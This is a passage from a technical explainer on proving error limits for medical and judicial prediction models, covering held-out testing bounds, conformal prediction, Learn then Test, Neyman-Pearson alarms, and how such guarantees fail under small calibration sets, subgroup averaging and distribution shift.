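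The solution is to treat training as a very large number of attempts. Let *F* be the set of all models that the training procedure could have produced, and |*F*| the number of models in it. Dividing δ by |*F*| in Hoeffding's formula gives a bound that holds for all of them at once, including whichever one the procedure picks:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln|*F*| + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

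If a rule list has three rules, each testing a different one of 100 yes-or-no conditions, there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 ways to choose and order the conditions. Each rule predicts yes or no, as does the default for cases that fit none of the rules, so there are 2^4 = 16 sets of predictions for each choice. This makes about 15.5 million lists, so ln|*F*| is about 16.6. With 7,000 training cases and δ = 5%, the margin is √((16.6 + 3.0)/14,000), or about 3.7 percentage points.

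This margin is surprisingly small for a search through 15.5 million models, because it depends only on the logarithm of their number. But the formula is useless for large models. A network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers has an ln|*F*| of about 22 million, which gives a margin of almost 4,000 percentage points. Langford describes a more refined method, the PAC-Bayes bound, that gives useful limits for some models of this type, but notes that bounds from training data are often too loose to use.

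So simplicity helps here, with two qualifications. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, stresses that such guarantees are relative to the chosen class of models. A small class makes it likely that the training error is close to the true error, but every model in the class may still be bad. Also, the margin shrinks when there are fewer candidate models, whether or not people can read them. A hospital choosing among 1,000 ready-made neural networks, none of them trained on its 7,000 cases, would get a margin of 2.7 points, smaller than the margin for the rule lists.

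On a fresh test set, the upper limit on a model's error rate doesn't depend on how simple the model is. A rule list and a neural network that each make 15 errors in 877 cases have the same limit. A fresh test is also usually better than a bound computed from the training data. By Hoeffding's formula, setting aside about 1,100 of the 7,000 cases gives the same 3.7-point margin for any model and leaves 5,900 for training. Langford found that the training-data bound is sometimes better on small datasets, where few cases can be set aside.

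### Errors too rare to test for

If a model fails on one patient in 10,000, a test on 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no failures. Proving that the error rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free cases, and proving a rate of at most one in a million takes about 3 million.

Engineers ran into this problem long before machine learning became common. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Observing that failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement doesn't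 help much, because finding the last few faults would still take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. Much medical and judicial software fits this description, because a computer can run through years of stored records in an afternoon. But cases with a known correct answer are scarce. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their 1993 paper on the subject, Littlewood and Strigini write that faster computers have made enormous simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt has shifted to other things, such as whether the answers used to score the test are correct.

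Medical test records often contain some wrong diagnoses. Suppose the recorded diagnosis is wrong for one patient in 200. In a test of 3,000 patients, a flawless model would appear to make about 15 errors, and the upper limit on its error rate would be about 0.8%, compared with 0.1% if it had appeared to make none. Adding more records with the same fault wouldn't bring the limit below 0.5%. Simulated patients would come with correct answers, but *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) warns that simulations can underestimate risk because they differ from the real environment. That seems especially likely for rare failures, because a simulator's designers may not know about the cases that cause them.

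Littlewood and Strigini deny ever setting a numerical limit on what testing can prove. That limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. When testing can't show that a system meets a requirement, they would either not deploy it or openly decide to tolerate more risk by accepting a less strict requirement, at least at first. A hospital could, for example, require a miss rate of at most 1%, which a test on 299 ill patients can demonstrate, and keep a doctor's review for the dangerous conditions where 1% is too high.

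## How can a model be made to keep its errors under a chosen limit?

If a finished model fails a held-out test, the developer can usually leave the model unchanged and change how the software uses its scores. The software can list several diagnoses when no single one scores high enough, raise an alarm at a lower score, or refer hard cases to a person. The developer uses calibration cases with known answers to work out how cautious these rules must be to meet the limit. The rules don't make the model more accurate. A poor model can meet the same limit as a good one, but with longer lists, more false alarms or more cases for people to review.

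### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. The "split" is between the training cases and the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure, which has three steps once the model is trained:

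1. Give each of the *n* calibration cases a score for how badly the model did on it. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer, so a patient whose true diagnosis got 70% scores 0.30.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the score at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new case, list every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff.

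Suppose a hospital has a model for chest pain, 99 calibration patients and an error limit of α = 0.10. The threshold is the 90th lowest calibration score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the software lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For the patient with chest pain in Humpherys and Jones's example, the list would contain reflux (52%), muscle or joint pain (18%) and acute coronary syndrome (18%). If the model gave another patient a 93% probability of reflux, the list would contain only reflux.

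The proof that such lists contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new patient and the calibration patients could be shuffled together without changing their statistics. If the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is ranked from lowest to highest with the 99 calibration scores, and there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The list omits the true diagnosis only if its score is higher than the 90th lowest calibration score, which puts it at rank 91 or above. Ten of the 100 ranks are that high, so the chance of an omission is 10%. For any *n*, the same reasoning gives coverage of at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). Angelopoulos and Bates credit the theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders.

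The proof holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even pure noise as scores would give valid coverage, but the lists would be random selections of diagnoses, long enough to include the true one 90% of the time. However, the proof assumes exchangeability, which *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) reports failing between retinal databases made with different cameras.

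A hospital also needs at least nine calibration patients for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. With only eight patients and α = 0.10, the formula requires the ninth-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the software can only list every diagnosis.

This guarantee has no δ. The 10% is an average over both the draw of calibration patients and new patients, so the coverage at a hospital that has already drawn its 99 patients may be above or below 90%. If many hospitals each calibrated on 99 patients, nearly half would have coverage below 90%, and about 6% would have coverage below 85%. With 999 patients each, the typical deviation from 90% would fall from three percentage points to one.

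Coverage also counts all omissions equally. The list above leaves out pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection, which are among the most dangerous possibilities. Because dissections are rare, the software could omit dissection for almost every patient who has one and still meet the 10% limit. The hospital can prevent this by calibrating each diagnosis separately, which Angelopoulos and Bates call class-conditional conformal prediction. The cutoff for dissection then comes only from calibration patients who had dissections, and the software omits it for at most 10% of such patients. This method requires at least nine dissections in the calibration set, and the software's lists will usually be longer.

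### Prediction sets for people on probation

*Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (Kuchibhotla and Berk, 2021) tests this method on the records of 102,555 people who began probation in a large American urban area between 2009 and 2013. The local probation department already used a model's forecasts to decide how closely to supervise each person. It put people with a forecast of "no arrest" under light supervision, after a randomised trial with 1,559 low-risk offenders in which rearrest rates were about the same whether an officer handled 150 cases or 400. People with worse forecasts could face home detention, frequent drug tests and GPS tracking.

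Kuchibhotla and Berk fitted a new model to half the records. It uses 17 facts, such as age and earlier arrests, to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes within two years: no arrest, arrest for a nonviolent crime and arrest for a violent one. They weighted the training so that forecasting "no arrest" for someone later arrested for violence counted about five times as much as the opposite mistake. This makes the model forecast violence more often. In the other half of the records, 19% of the "no arrest" forecasts were wrong, compared with 47% of the "nonviolent" and 69% of the "violent" ones.

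They then used this other half to calibrate prediction sets. An outcome's score is its probability plus the probabilities of all less likely outcomes, so a high score means a good fit, and the most likely outcome always scores 1. The set contains every outcome that scores at least 0.60 with a 30% error limit, or at least 0.26 with a 5% limit. One person's predicted probabilities were 60% for no arrest, 24% for a nonviolent arrest and 15% for a violent one. These outcomes score 1, about 0.4 and 0.15, so the set is "no arrest" under the 30% limit and "no arrest or nonviolent arrest" under the 5% limit.

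The table shows the share of people whose set had each size.

| Most likely outcome | One outcome (30% limit) | Two (30% limit) | One (5% limit) | Two (5% limit) | All three (5% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 83.5% | 16.5% | 0% | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 72.0% | 28.0% | 0% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Violent arrest | 62.4% | 37.6% | 0% | 51.0% | 49.0% |

Under the 5% limit, nobody got a set with a single outcome. Almost half the people with a "violent" forecast got a set with all three outcomes. That set can't be wrong, but a probation officer learns nothing from it. The reason is probably that the 17 facts don't predict arrests well enough to support a single forecast at that limit, not that the method is flawed.

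The 30% limit gives more definite answers, but they are least reliable for forecasts of violence, where they matter most. The model forecast violence for 8,914 people, and about 5,560 of them got a set containing only "violent arrest". Police later arrested 2,751 of the 8,914 for a violent crime, so at least half of those sets were wrong. The overall error rate still stays within the limit because errors are much rarer among people with a "no arrest" forecast.

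Kuchibhotla and Berk also tried calibrating separately for each forecast, which enforces the 30% limit within each group. Everyone with a "no arrest" forecast then got a single predicted outcome, but nobody with a "violent" forecast did. This version is better for a court or probation department, since people with a "violent" forecast face the harshest supervision and gain nothing from the model's accuracy about others.

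### Limits on other kinds of error

An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, can show several problems at once. A list that includes three of a patient's four problems is better than one that includes none, but both count as errors under coverage. *Conformal risk control* instead limits the expected value of a loss, which can be any number from 0 to 1 but must never rise when the list gets longer.

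Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, apply it to a neural network that gives a probability for each of 23 ECG findings. Their loss is the share of a patient's true findings that the list omits. The software lists every finding with a probability of at least *t*, and *t* is the highest value for which

(total loss over the *n* calibration cases + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

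The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the list omits all of the new patient's findings. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, the total loss can be at most 9. If each case's loss is either 0 or 1, this permits nine omissions, which puts the cutoff at the 90th score. Split conformal prediction is therefore a special case of conformal risk control.

With a 5% limit, the lists contained 4.13 findings and omitted 5.4% of a test recording's true findings on average. A 10% limit shortened the lists to 2.92 findings and omitted 10.0%, while a 20% limit shortened them to 1.95 and omitted 20.1%. Results slightly over the limit are compatible with the guarantee, which covers only the average over many calibration sets. A bigger weakness is that a missed heart attack counts the same as a missed minor irregularity. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this and leave separate limits for each finding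 to future work.

#### Learn then Test

A hospital that wants a limit for its own calibration set, with a stated failure probability δ, can use *Learn then Test*. The developer first fixes a list of candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration results. For each one, the developer computes an upper bound on the error rate, such as the Clopper-Pearson bound, using δ divided by the number of candidates as the failure probability. The developer certifies every threshold whose bound is at most the chosen limit α. By the union bound, the probability that any certified threshold has a true error rate above α is at most δ, so the developer can pick whichever certified threshold is most useful.

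With 50 thresholds and δ = 10%, each threshold has to pass its test at the 0.2% level. Certifying one at α = 5% then takes 122 answered cases without an error, compared with 45 if there were only one candidate. The developer can avoid needing the extra cases by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ, because the developer can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

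Learn then Test also works when a stricter threshold doesn't always lower the error rate. This is common when the limit applies only to the cases the software answers. Raising the threshold removes some correct answers along with the wrong ones, so the error rate among the remaining answers can go up. Sometimes no threshold passes the test, and then the software can't answer any cases.

#### Neyman-Pearson classification

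A hospital may want a sepsis alarm that keeps missed cases within a firm limit and, subject to that limit, raises as few false alarms as possible. *Neyman-Pearson classification* does this. It is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose theory of testing also treats the two kinds of error differently. The hospital chooses a protected class, here the patients with sepsis, and the method keeps the error rate for that class at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ.

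If the hospital sets the alarm's threshold at the lowest calibration score among *n* sepsis patients, the alarm catches all *n* but may still miss future patients. Its true miss rate exceeds 5% only if all *n* patients scored above the 5th percentile for all sepsis patients. The chance of that is 0.95^*n*, which is 5.1% for 58 patients and 4.8% for 59. With α = δ = 0.05, the hospital therefore needs at least 59 sepsis patients. If it has fewer, even the lowest score is too high a threshold, and the hospital can certify only an alarm that rings for everyone.

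With scores from more sepsis patients, the hospital can set a higher threshold and have fewer false alarms. With 93 patients, it can use the second lowest score as the threshold. In general, it can use the *k*-th lowest if the chance that fewer than *k* of the *n* patients fall in the bottom 5% is at most δ.

A held-out test also takes 59 error-free cases to prove a 5% limit, but the developer has to hope that the model makes no mistakes, whereas here the hospital sets the threshold so that the calibration set contains none. It can use the same data to set the threshold and prove the limit because it fixed the rank, *k*, beforehand. To certify the 60% catch rate that Wong and colleagues used, with δ = 5% and 500 sepsis patients, a hospital would need to set the threshold at the 182nd lowest score, which catches about 64% of them, because the guarantee requires a margin of about four percentage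 points.

The limit covers only errors on the protected class. If a hospital also wants to cap false alarms, it needs a separate test on patients without sepsis, and a weak model may not be able to meet both limits. In a bail decision, the court would have to choose whom to protect, and either choice would favor one side.

### Acting on some cases and deferring the rest

A doctor who receives three possible diagnoses still has to choose among them. Software is often more useful if it gives a single answer when it can do so safely and defers the other cases to a person or a further test. The error rate then has to stay under the limit among the cases it answers.

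If doctors act whenever a 95% prediction set contains only one diagnosis, more than 5% of the diagnoses they act on can be wrong. Suppose the software builds sets for 1,000 patients and 50 of the sets omit the true diagnosis, as a 5% limit allows. If 300 sets contain one diagnosis and all 50 errors are among these, doctors will act on 300 diagnoses and one in six will be wrong. This is plausible because a set that lists every diagnosis can't omit the true one, so errors occur only in shorter sets.

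StratCP, a method that the Zitnik Lab at Harvard released in 2026, is designed to control errors among the patients doctors act on. It works with an existing *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. One test used UNI, a model for microscope slides, to predict whether a brain tumour carries an IDH mutation. Pathologists need to know this to classify the tumour, and they usually find out with a molecular test.

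#### Choosing whom to act on

For each new patient, StratCP computes a *conformal p-value* for the call "IDH-mutant". In its basic form, this is

*p* = (1 + number of calibration patients without the mutation who scored at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration patients)

A low *p* means that very few calibration patients without the mutation scored as high as the new patient. By the earlier ranking argument, the chance that a new patient lacks the mutation and gets a *p* of at most *t* is no more than *t*.

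The software then sorts the p-values of the *m* new patients and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th lowest is at most α × *k*/*m*. It calls the tumours with the *k* lowest p-values mutant. This rule is called the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Suppose α is 5% and 40 of 200 new patients have p-values of at most 0.01. Since 0.05 × 40/200 = 0.01, the software calls all 40 tumours mutant. On average, at most 200 × 0.01 = 2 patients without the mutation get a p-value that low, which is 5% of 40.

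The procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of wrong calls among those the software makes.

#### Listing possibilities for everyone else

The deferred patients are harder cases than average, so a cutoff calibrated on all patients would give them too little coverage. StratCP therefore applies its selection rule to the calibration patients too and keeps only those it would have deferred. It uses this group to calibrate the prediction sets, so a 95% set contains the true answer for at least 95% of deferred patients. An optional step uses medical guidelines to put diagnoses with similar follow-up in the same set, without changing the coverage.

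In the IDH test, 4.6% of StratCP's "mutant" calls were wrong, within the 5% limit. The figure was 9.6% for standard conformal prediction, which made a call whenever the prediction set had one entry. Another test selected patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, who were expected to survive at least 18 months. Of the patients StratCP selected, 95.4% survived that long, compared with 77.7% of those selected by a simple rule that accepted the model's most likely outcome.

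The shortcut doesn't always exceed the error limit. In a test with 39 eye conditions, standard conformal prediction was wrong in 4.0% of its calls and StratCP in 4.8%, but StratCP could act on an average of 119 patients, compared with 98. Standard conformal prediction can therefore be too lax or too cautious, and a hospital wouldn't know which without checking. Zitnik Lab also applied StratCP to models that read health records, where the gains were largest for rarer and more serious conditions.

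Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* that skipping the molecular test would save about $1,650 and 8.7 laboratory days for each patient with the most common aggressive type of glioma. They list trials on new patients as future work.

#### What a false discovery rate promises a patient

Jin, Moon and Zitnik also describe StratCP as offering "per-patient error control", which is too strong. A 5% false discovery rate means that if a hospital used the procedure many times, the share of wrong calls would average at most 5%. It doesn't mean that each patient with a "mutant" call has a 5% chance of being misdiagnosed. Suppose that 30 of the 40 selected patients have clear-cut tumours and a 1% chance of error each, while the other ten are borderline and have a 17% chance each. The expected number of errors is 0.3 + 1.7 = 2, which is 5% of 40, but a borderline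 patient's risk is more than three times the limit.

The limit also does not hold for every batch. By definition, the error share is zero whenever the software selects nobody. If it selected nobody in nine weeks out of ten and half of its calls in the tenth week were wrong, its false discovery rate would be 5%. A hospital that makes few calls should therefore also ask for the error rate among calls actually made, which Learn then Test can limit. The false discovery rate also does not limit how many mutant tumours the software misses. Patients with those tumours are deferred and depend on the lists and on whoever does the follow-up.

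### Adding guarantees to existing black boxes

These methods use only a model's outputs, so a hospital can apply them to a black box it has bought, as long as the software reports scores and the hospital has labelled cases. Other methods add a separate check to a model that is too expensive to retrain.

#### Error correctors

In *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024) add an error corrector, a small second model that accepts or rejects each of a classifier's answers. For each label, they collect cases in which the classifier gave that label wrongly and reduce the classifier's internal values for each case to a single number. They then set a cutoff so that a chosen share, Δ, of these errors falls at or below it. The corrector rejects any later answer whose number is at or below that label's cutoff,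 and a person or another model can take over.

If there are *m* known errors, the chance of rejecting a new error is at least the largest value, over all ε between 0 and 1, of

(Δ − ε) × (1 − 2*e*^(−2*m*ε²))

In one class, the cutoff caught 91.7% of 288 known errors, which guarantees that the corrector rejects at least 81% of new errors. With 45 known errors and 77.8% caught, the guarantee falls to 54%. These bounds are looser than they need to be. By the ranking argument from conformal prediction, if 264 of 288 known errors fall at or below the cutoff, a new error has a probability of at least 264/289, or 91%, of doing the same.

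The experiment used photographs of broken Roman pottery, but its results are a reason for caution in medicine. In two of the five classes, the corrector accepted a larger share of errors than the bound allowed. In the worse of the two, it accepted 11 of 15 errors (73%), and the limit was 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors, but if the true rate had been 46%, the corrector would have accepted 11 or more only about 3% of the time. A more likely cause is that they used the same data to design the corrector and to set its cutoff. They acknowledge that the theorem requires separate data.

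If the classifier is poor, a corrector can catch most errors and still accept many wrong answers. This corrector rejected 730 of 887 test answers, and 49 of the 157 it accepted were wrong. The theorem doesn't limit this 31% error rate among accepted answers, which is the rate a doctor would care about.

#### Filtering facts extracted by language models

In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) limit the share of errors among the facts a language model extracts from medical text. They compute the model's confidence in each fact from the probabilities it assigns to the fact's words. They then use half of the data to find the lowest confidence cutoff that keeps the share of wrong facts among those accepted within the limit. Facts below the cutoff go to a person.

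GPT-4.1 extracted 128,906 facts from drug labels, and a second language model judged 97.7% of them correct, so a 5% error limit required no filtering. But only 74.3% of the facts about use in children were correct, and a hospital that applied the limit only to the full set would have accepted all of them. No cutoff could bring the errors in this group down to 5%.

Radiology reports were harder to filter. With a 5% limit, the filter rejected everything. With a 10% limit, it rejected 59% of the facts from GPT-4.1 and 20% of those from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Among the facts it accepted in the other half of the data, 12.4% of GPT-4.1's and 13.0% of Llama 4 Maverick's were wrong, so both error rates exceeded the limit.

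Shrestha and Kim describe their limit as guaranteed, but their rule picks the most permissive cutoff that met the limit in the calibration data, and some cutoffs will have met it by chance. Learn then Test would correct for this by requiring an upper bound on the error rate to stay below 10%. Even then, the developer would have to account for the data coming from only 100 reports, since several facts from one report are not independent cases.

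#### Certifying a cheaper copy

A hospital may want to run a language model on its own computers to keep patient data on site, but the best open models need a lot of memory. *Quantization* shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The smaller model usually, but not always, gives the same answers as the original.

*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) introduces CERTA, a method for deciding when the copy can be used in place of the original model. In the paper's experiment, a model has to accept or reject a fact or answer extracted from a patient's case report. CERTA measures the margin by which the copy scores one decision above the other and uses Learn then Test to find a threshold for that margin. The copy's decision is used if the margin is above the threshold, and otherwise the original model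 decides. The limit applies to how often the copy disagrees with the original among the decisions left to the copy.

Lazem and Teahan tested 11 models on 2,500 decisions, half for calibration and half for testing. With a 5% limit, the 4-bit copies could handle between 82% and 100% of the decisions, depending on the model. The memory needed for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest, fell from 146 GB to 43 GB. Most of these figures come from a version that chose its candidate thresholds using the calibration data, so it doesn't strictly meet the proof's conditions. A stricter version that used separate data to choose the thresholds gave similar results, though somewhat worse for some models.

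The limit on overall error again allowed a higher error rate in one group. Among the "reject" decisions of the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B, the copy disagreed with the original 17.4% of the time. Lazem and Teahan therefore recommend separate thresholds for "accept" and "reject". With separate thresholds, every "reject" decision had to go to the original for three of the 11 models, in two cases because there were too few such decisions to certify any threshold.

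CERTA limits how often the copy disagrees with the original model, but if the original is wrong about a patient, a copy that agrees with it is wrong too. To limit medical errors, a hospital could combine CERTA's certificate with a test of the original. If the original is wrong in at most 10% of the decisions left to the copy, and the copy disagrees with it in at most 5% of them, then the copy is wrong in at most 15%. The probability that this combined limit fails is at most the sum of the two limits' failure probabilities. Lazem and Teahan could not establish a limit on the original models' errors because no clinicians graded those models' decisions.

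## When do these guarantees fail in clinics and courts?

When a proven error limit fails in practice, it is usually for one of four reasons: the calibration set was unlucky, the errors fall mostly on one group, new cases differ from the calibration cases, or the recorded outcomes are wrong or missing. The first two problems can occur even when every assumption of the proof is true, because the usual guarantee holds only on average.

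### One unlucky calibration set

Split conformal prediction promises 90% coverage on average over many calibration sets, but a hospital may calibrate once and then use the same cutoff for years. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the coverage it will get. With *n* calibration cases, an error limit of α and no tied scores, coverage follows the beta distribution

Beta(*n* + 1 − *l*, *l*), where *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down.

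For a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

Many medical datasets are small, and calibrating on a small dataset can leave coverage well below its target. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, trained a model to sort images of colon tissue into nine types and calibrated it many times on small sets of images. With 10 images per set and a 90% target, coverage fell below 85% in 19% of the calibrations, close to the 20% that theory predicts. With ten images, the cutoff is the highest of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% only if all ten come from the lowest 85% of scores in the population, which has a probability of 0.85^10. Average coverage was still above 90%, so reporting only the average would hide the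 problem. With 200 images per set, coverage almost never fell below 85%.

A hospital can get a guarantee for the one calibration set it has by aiming for more coverage than it needs. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how much more, using the same binomial formula as for a held-out test. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage, a hospital with 99 calibration patients should set the cutoff at the 95th lowest score instead of the 90th. With 999 patients, it needs roughly the 915th instead of the 900th. With fewer than 29, no cutoff is high enough, and the software has to list every diagnosis. (29 is also the number of error-free test cases that prove a 10% limit.)

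Kladny and colleagues consider this kind of guarantee informative only for very large calibration sets, which seems too pessimistic. The extra caution amounts to five percentage points with 99 patients and about one and a half with 999.

### Averages that hide a group

The usual guarantee is for *marginal coverage*, the average over everyone. Patients care more about *conditional coverage*, the rate among people like them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for nobody under 25, if few patients are that young. In general, an overall error limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/π in a group that makes up a share π of the population. For example, a 10% limit allows a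 50% error rate in a group that makes up a fifth of the patients.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, looked for such groups among 400 people in one Alzheimer's study and 658 in another. Their models forecast biomarkers and cognitive scores one, two and four years ahead. Each forecast comes with a range, and a visit counts as covered only if every range contains the true value. Before looking at coverage, they chose one group for each of nine attributes, taking the highest-risk group where there was one. The table gives some results from the smaller study, for one of the two models and a 90% target.

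| Group | Test visits | One cutoff for everyone | Separate cutoff for the group | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Diagnosed with Alzheimer's | 55 | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| Dementia severity score (CDR-SB) above 4 | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |

A figure based on 40 visits is weak evidence on its own, but the pattern held across both studies. With one cutoff for everyone, coverage of the groups at high clinical risk was 6.1 percentage points too low on average (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9). Coverage of groups defined by age, sex, education or race was on target on average, but it was about five points too low for people aged 80 or over.

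Zhong and colleagues attribute failures in 57 of 68 checks to the single cutoff in their abstract. But in their detailed results, the failure rate was 44% for the single cutoff and 71% for separate cutoffs, so the 57 probably includes every check in which either method failed.

A single cutoff for all groups is too low for a group whose forecasts are often far off, and collecting more data doesn't fix this. Separate cutoffs for each group fail when a group has too few calibration cases. The standard formula then gives an unlimited range, which would be useless to a doctor, so Zhong and colleagues used the group's highest score instead. With *n* cases, this gives coverage of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is only 80% for a group of four.

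The repair keeps separate cutoffs but uses more calibration cases for each. Zhong and colleagues split the patients into ten parts and score each part with a model that wasn't trained on it, so patients from the other nine parts can all serve for calibration. This raised the typical group from about 17 visits to 78. They also never let a group's cutoff fall below the one for the whole population. The repaired method met the target for 91% of the high-risk groups. Its ranges were typically 1.2 times as wide as those from a single cutoff, and 2.1 times as wide for the group with severe dementia scores.

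Reusing patients in this way weakens the guarantee. For a 90% target, the theorem guarantees only slightly under 80% coverage across all patients, so it doesn't guarantee the good results measured within groups. Even with the repair, coverage was only 86% for people with both the risk gene and a severity score above 4, a group with about 12 calibration cases.

### Why nobody can promise coverage for each individual

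Ideally, a list of diagnoses would have a 90% chance of containing the right one for each patient, given everything in that patient's record. Vovk proves that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, unless its lists are nearly useless.

Suppose a new patient has a combination of age, blood values and ECG readings that no earlier patient had exactly. The calibration data cannot rule out that everyone with this combination has an aortic dissection, even if dissections are rare among patients who differ slightly. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for patients with this combination, whatever the truth, must therefore list dissection at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other diagnosis, so with five possible diagnoses, the list must contain at least 4.5 of them on average.

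The theorem doesn't apply to records that recur exactly. If a model uses only three yes-or-no facts, there are eight possible records, and a hospital can calibrate separately for each. But patients who share those three facts may still differ in ways that affect their risk. With enough data, statisticians can also get approximate individual coverage by assuming that similar patients have similar risks, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

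Barber and colleagues studied a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude solution is to build prediction sets with 99.5% coverage for everyone. Even if all the errors fell in one tenth of the population, the error rate there would be 0.5%/10% = 5%. They prove that no method can do essentially better than this, so in practice a hospital has to name the groups it wants to protect.

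*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers a way to do so for many groups at once. In the Alzheimer's data, it covered the high-risk groups about as well as the repaired method but needed wider ranges for the rare ones. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, point out two further drawbacks of naming groups. The software may need sensitive facts such as a patient's ethnicity, and protecting the hardest group can lengthen everyone's lists. Their alternative learns which patients have similar error patterns and pools their calibration data. It still guarantees only marginal coverage, and how much it helps a group depends on how well the software learns these patterns.

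Medical writers sometimes overlook these limits. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a blog post signed "Jessica", criticises a commentary in *Nature Medicine* for describing conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to each patient individually, even though the software builds each list from that patient's own data.

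### Prediction sets and race in release decisions

In courts, the problem of hidden groups is most serious for race. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021) used the records of 300,000 people at arraignment, the hearing at which a court may decide whether to release a defendant. Their model forecasts whether police will arrest the defendant for a violent crime within 21 months. They trained it only on White defendants so that it couldn't learn to treat the races differently.

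The model still forecast violence for 41% of Black defendants and 28% of White ones, while the actual rates of violent arrest were 11.3% and 7.5%. Berk and Kuchibhotla attribute the gap in forecasts to differences in the records, such as Black defendants' younger age at their first adult charge. When they gave more weight to Black defendants whose records resembled those of White defendants, the 41% in the summary table fell to 29%, but no defendant's forecast changed.

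Berk and Kuchibhotla then built 95% prediction sets. The weighting barely changed the cutoffs, which they take as evidence that differences between the records did not matter here. This result doesn't establish equal coverage for both races, because a Black and a White defendant with the same record may have different chances of arrest. Berk and Kuchibhotla call equal chances "implausible".

In a random sample of 15 Black defendants, eight received a prediction set containing both outcomes, which gives a judge no information. Berk and Kuchibhotla say that a set containing only "violent arrest" is correct with 95% probability, but the guarantee doesn't support this, because the errors may be concentrated in single-outcome sets. A follow-up, *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (2021), addresses only fairness between groups and makes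 no claim about whether a particular defendant is treated fairly.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Suppose that 90% of a hospital's calibration patients are routine cases and 10% are complex, and that the software omits the true diagnosis for 5% of the routine patients and 55% of the complex ones. The overall omission rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, which meets the guarantee. If a second hospital uses the same cutoff and has the same omission rate for each kind of patient, but half its patients are complex, its overall rate is 30%.

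*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. All five had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on test patients from that hospital. The target coverage was 90%, and actual coverage was between 80% and 98% for those test patients but between 21% and 25% for 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

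This was a harsh stress test. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled in the missing values with typical ones from Vellore. Only 23 of the 97 patients had kidney disease, as defined by a single blood test. The models ranked the Boston patients about as well as guessing would, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.58. No careful hospital would use a model this way, so the study doesn't show how far coverage usually falls.

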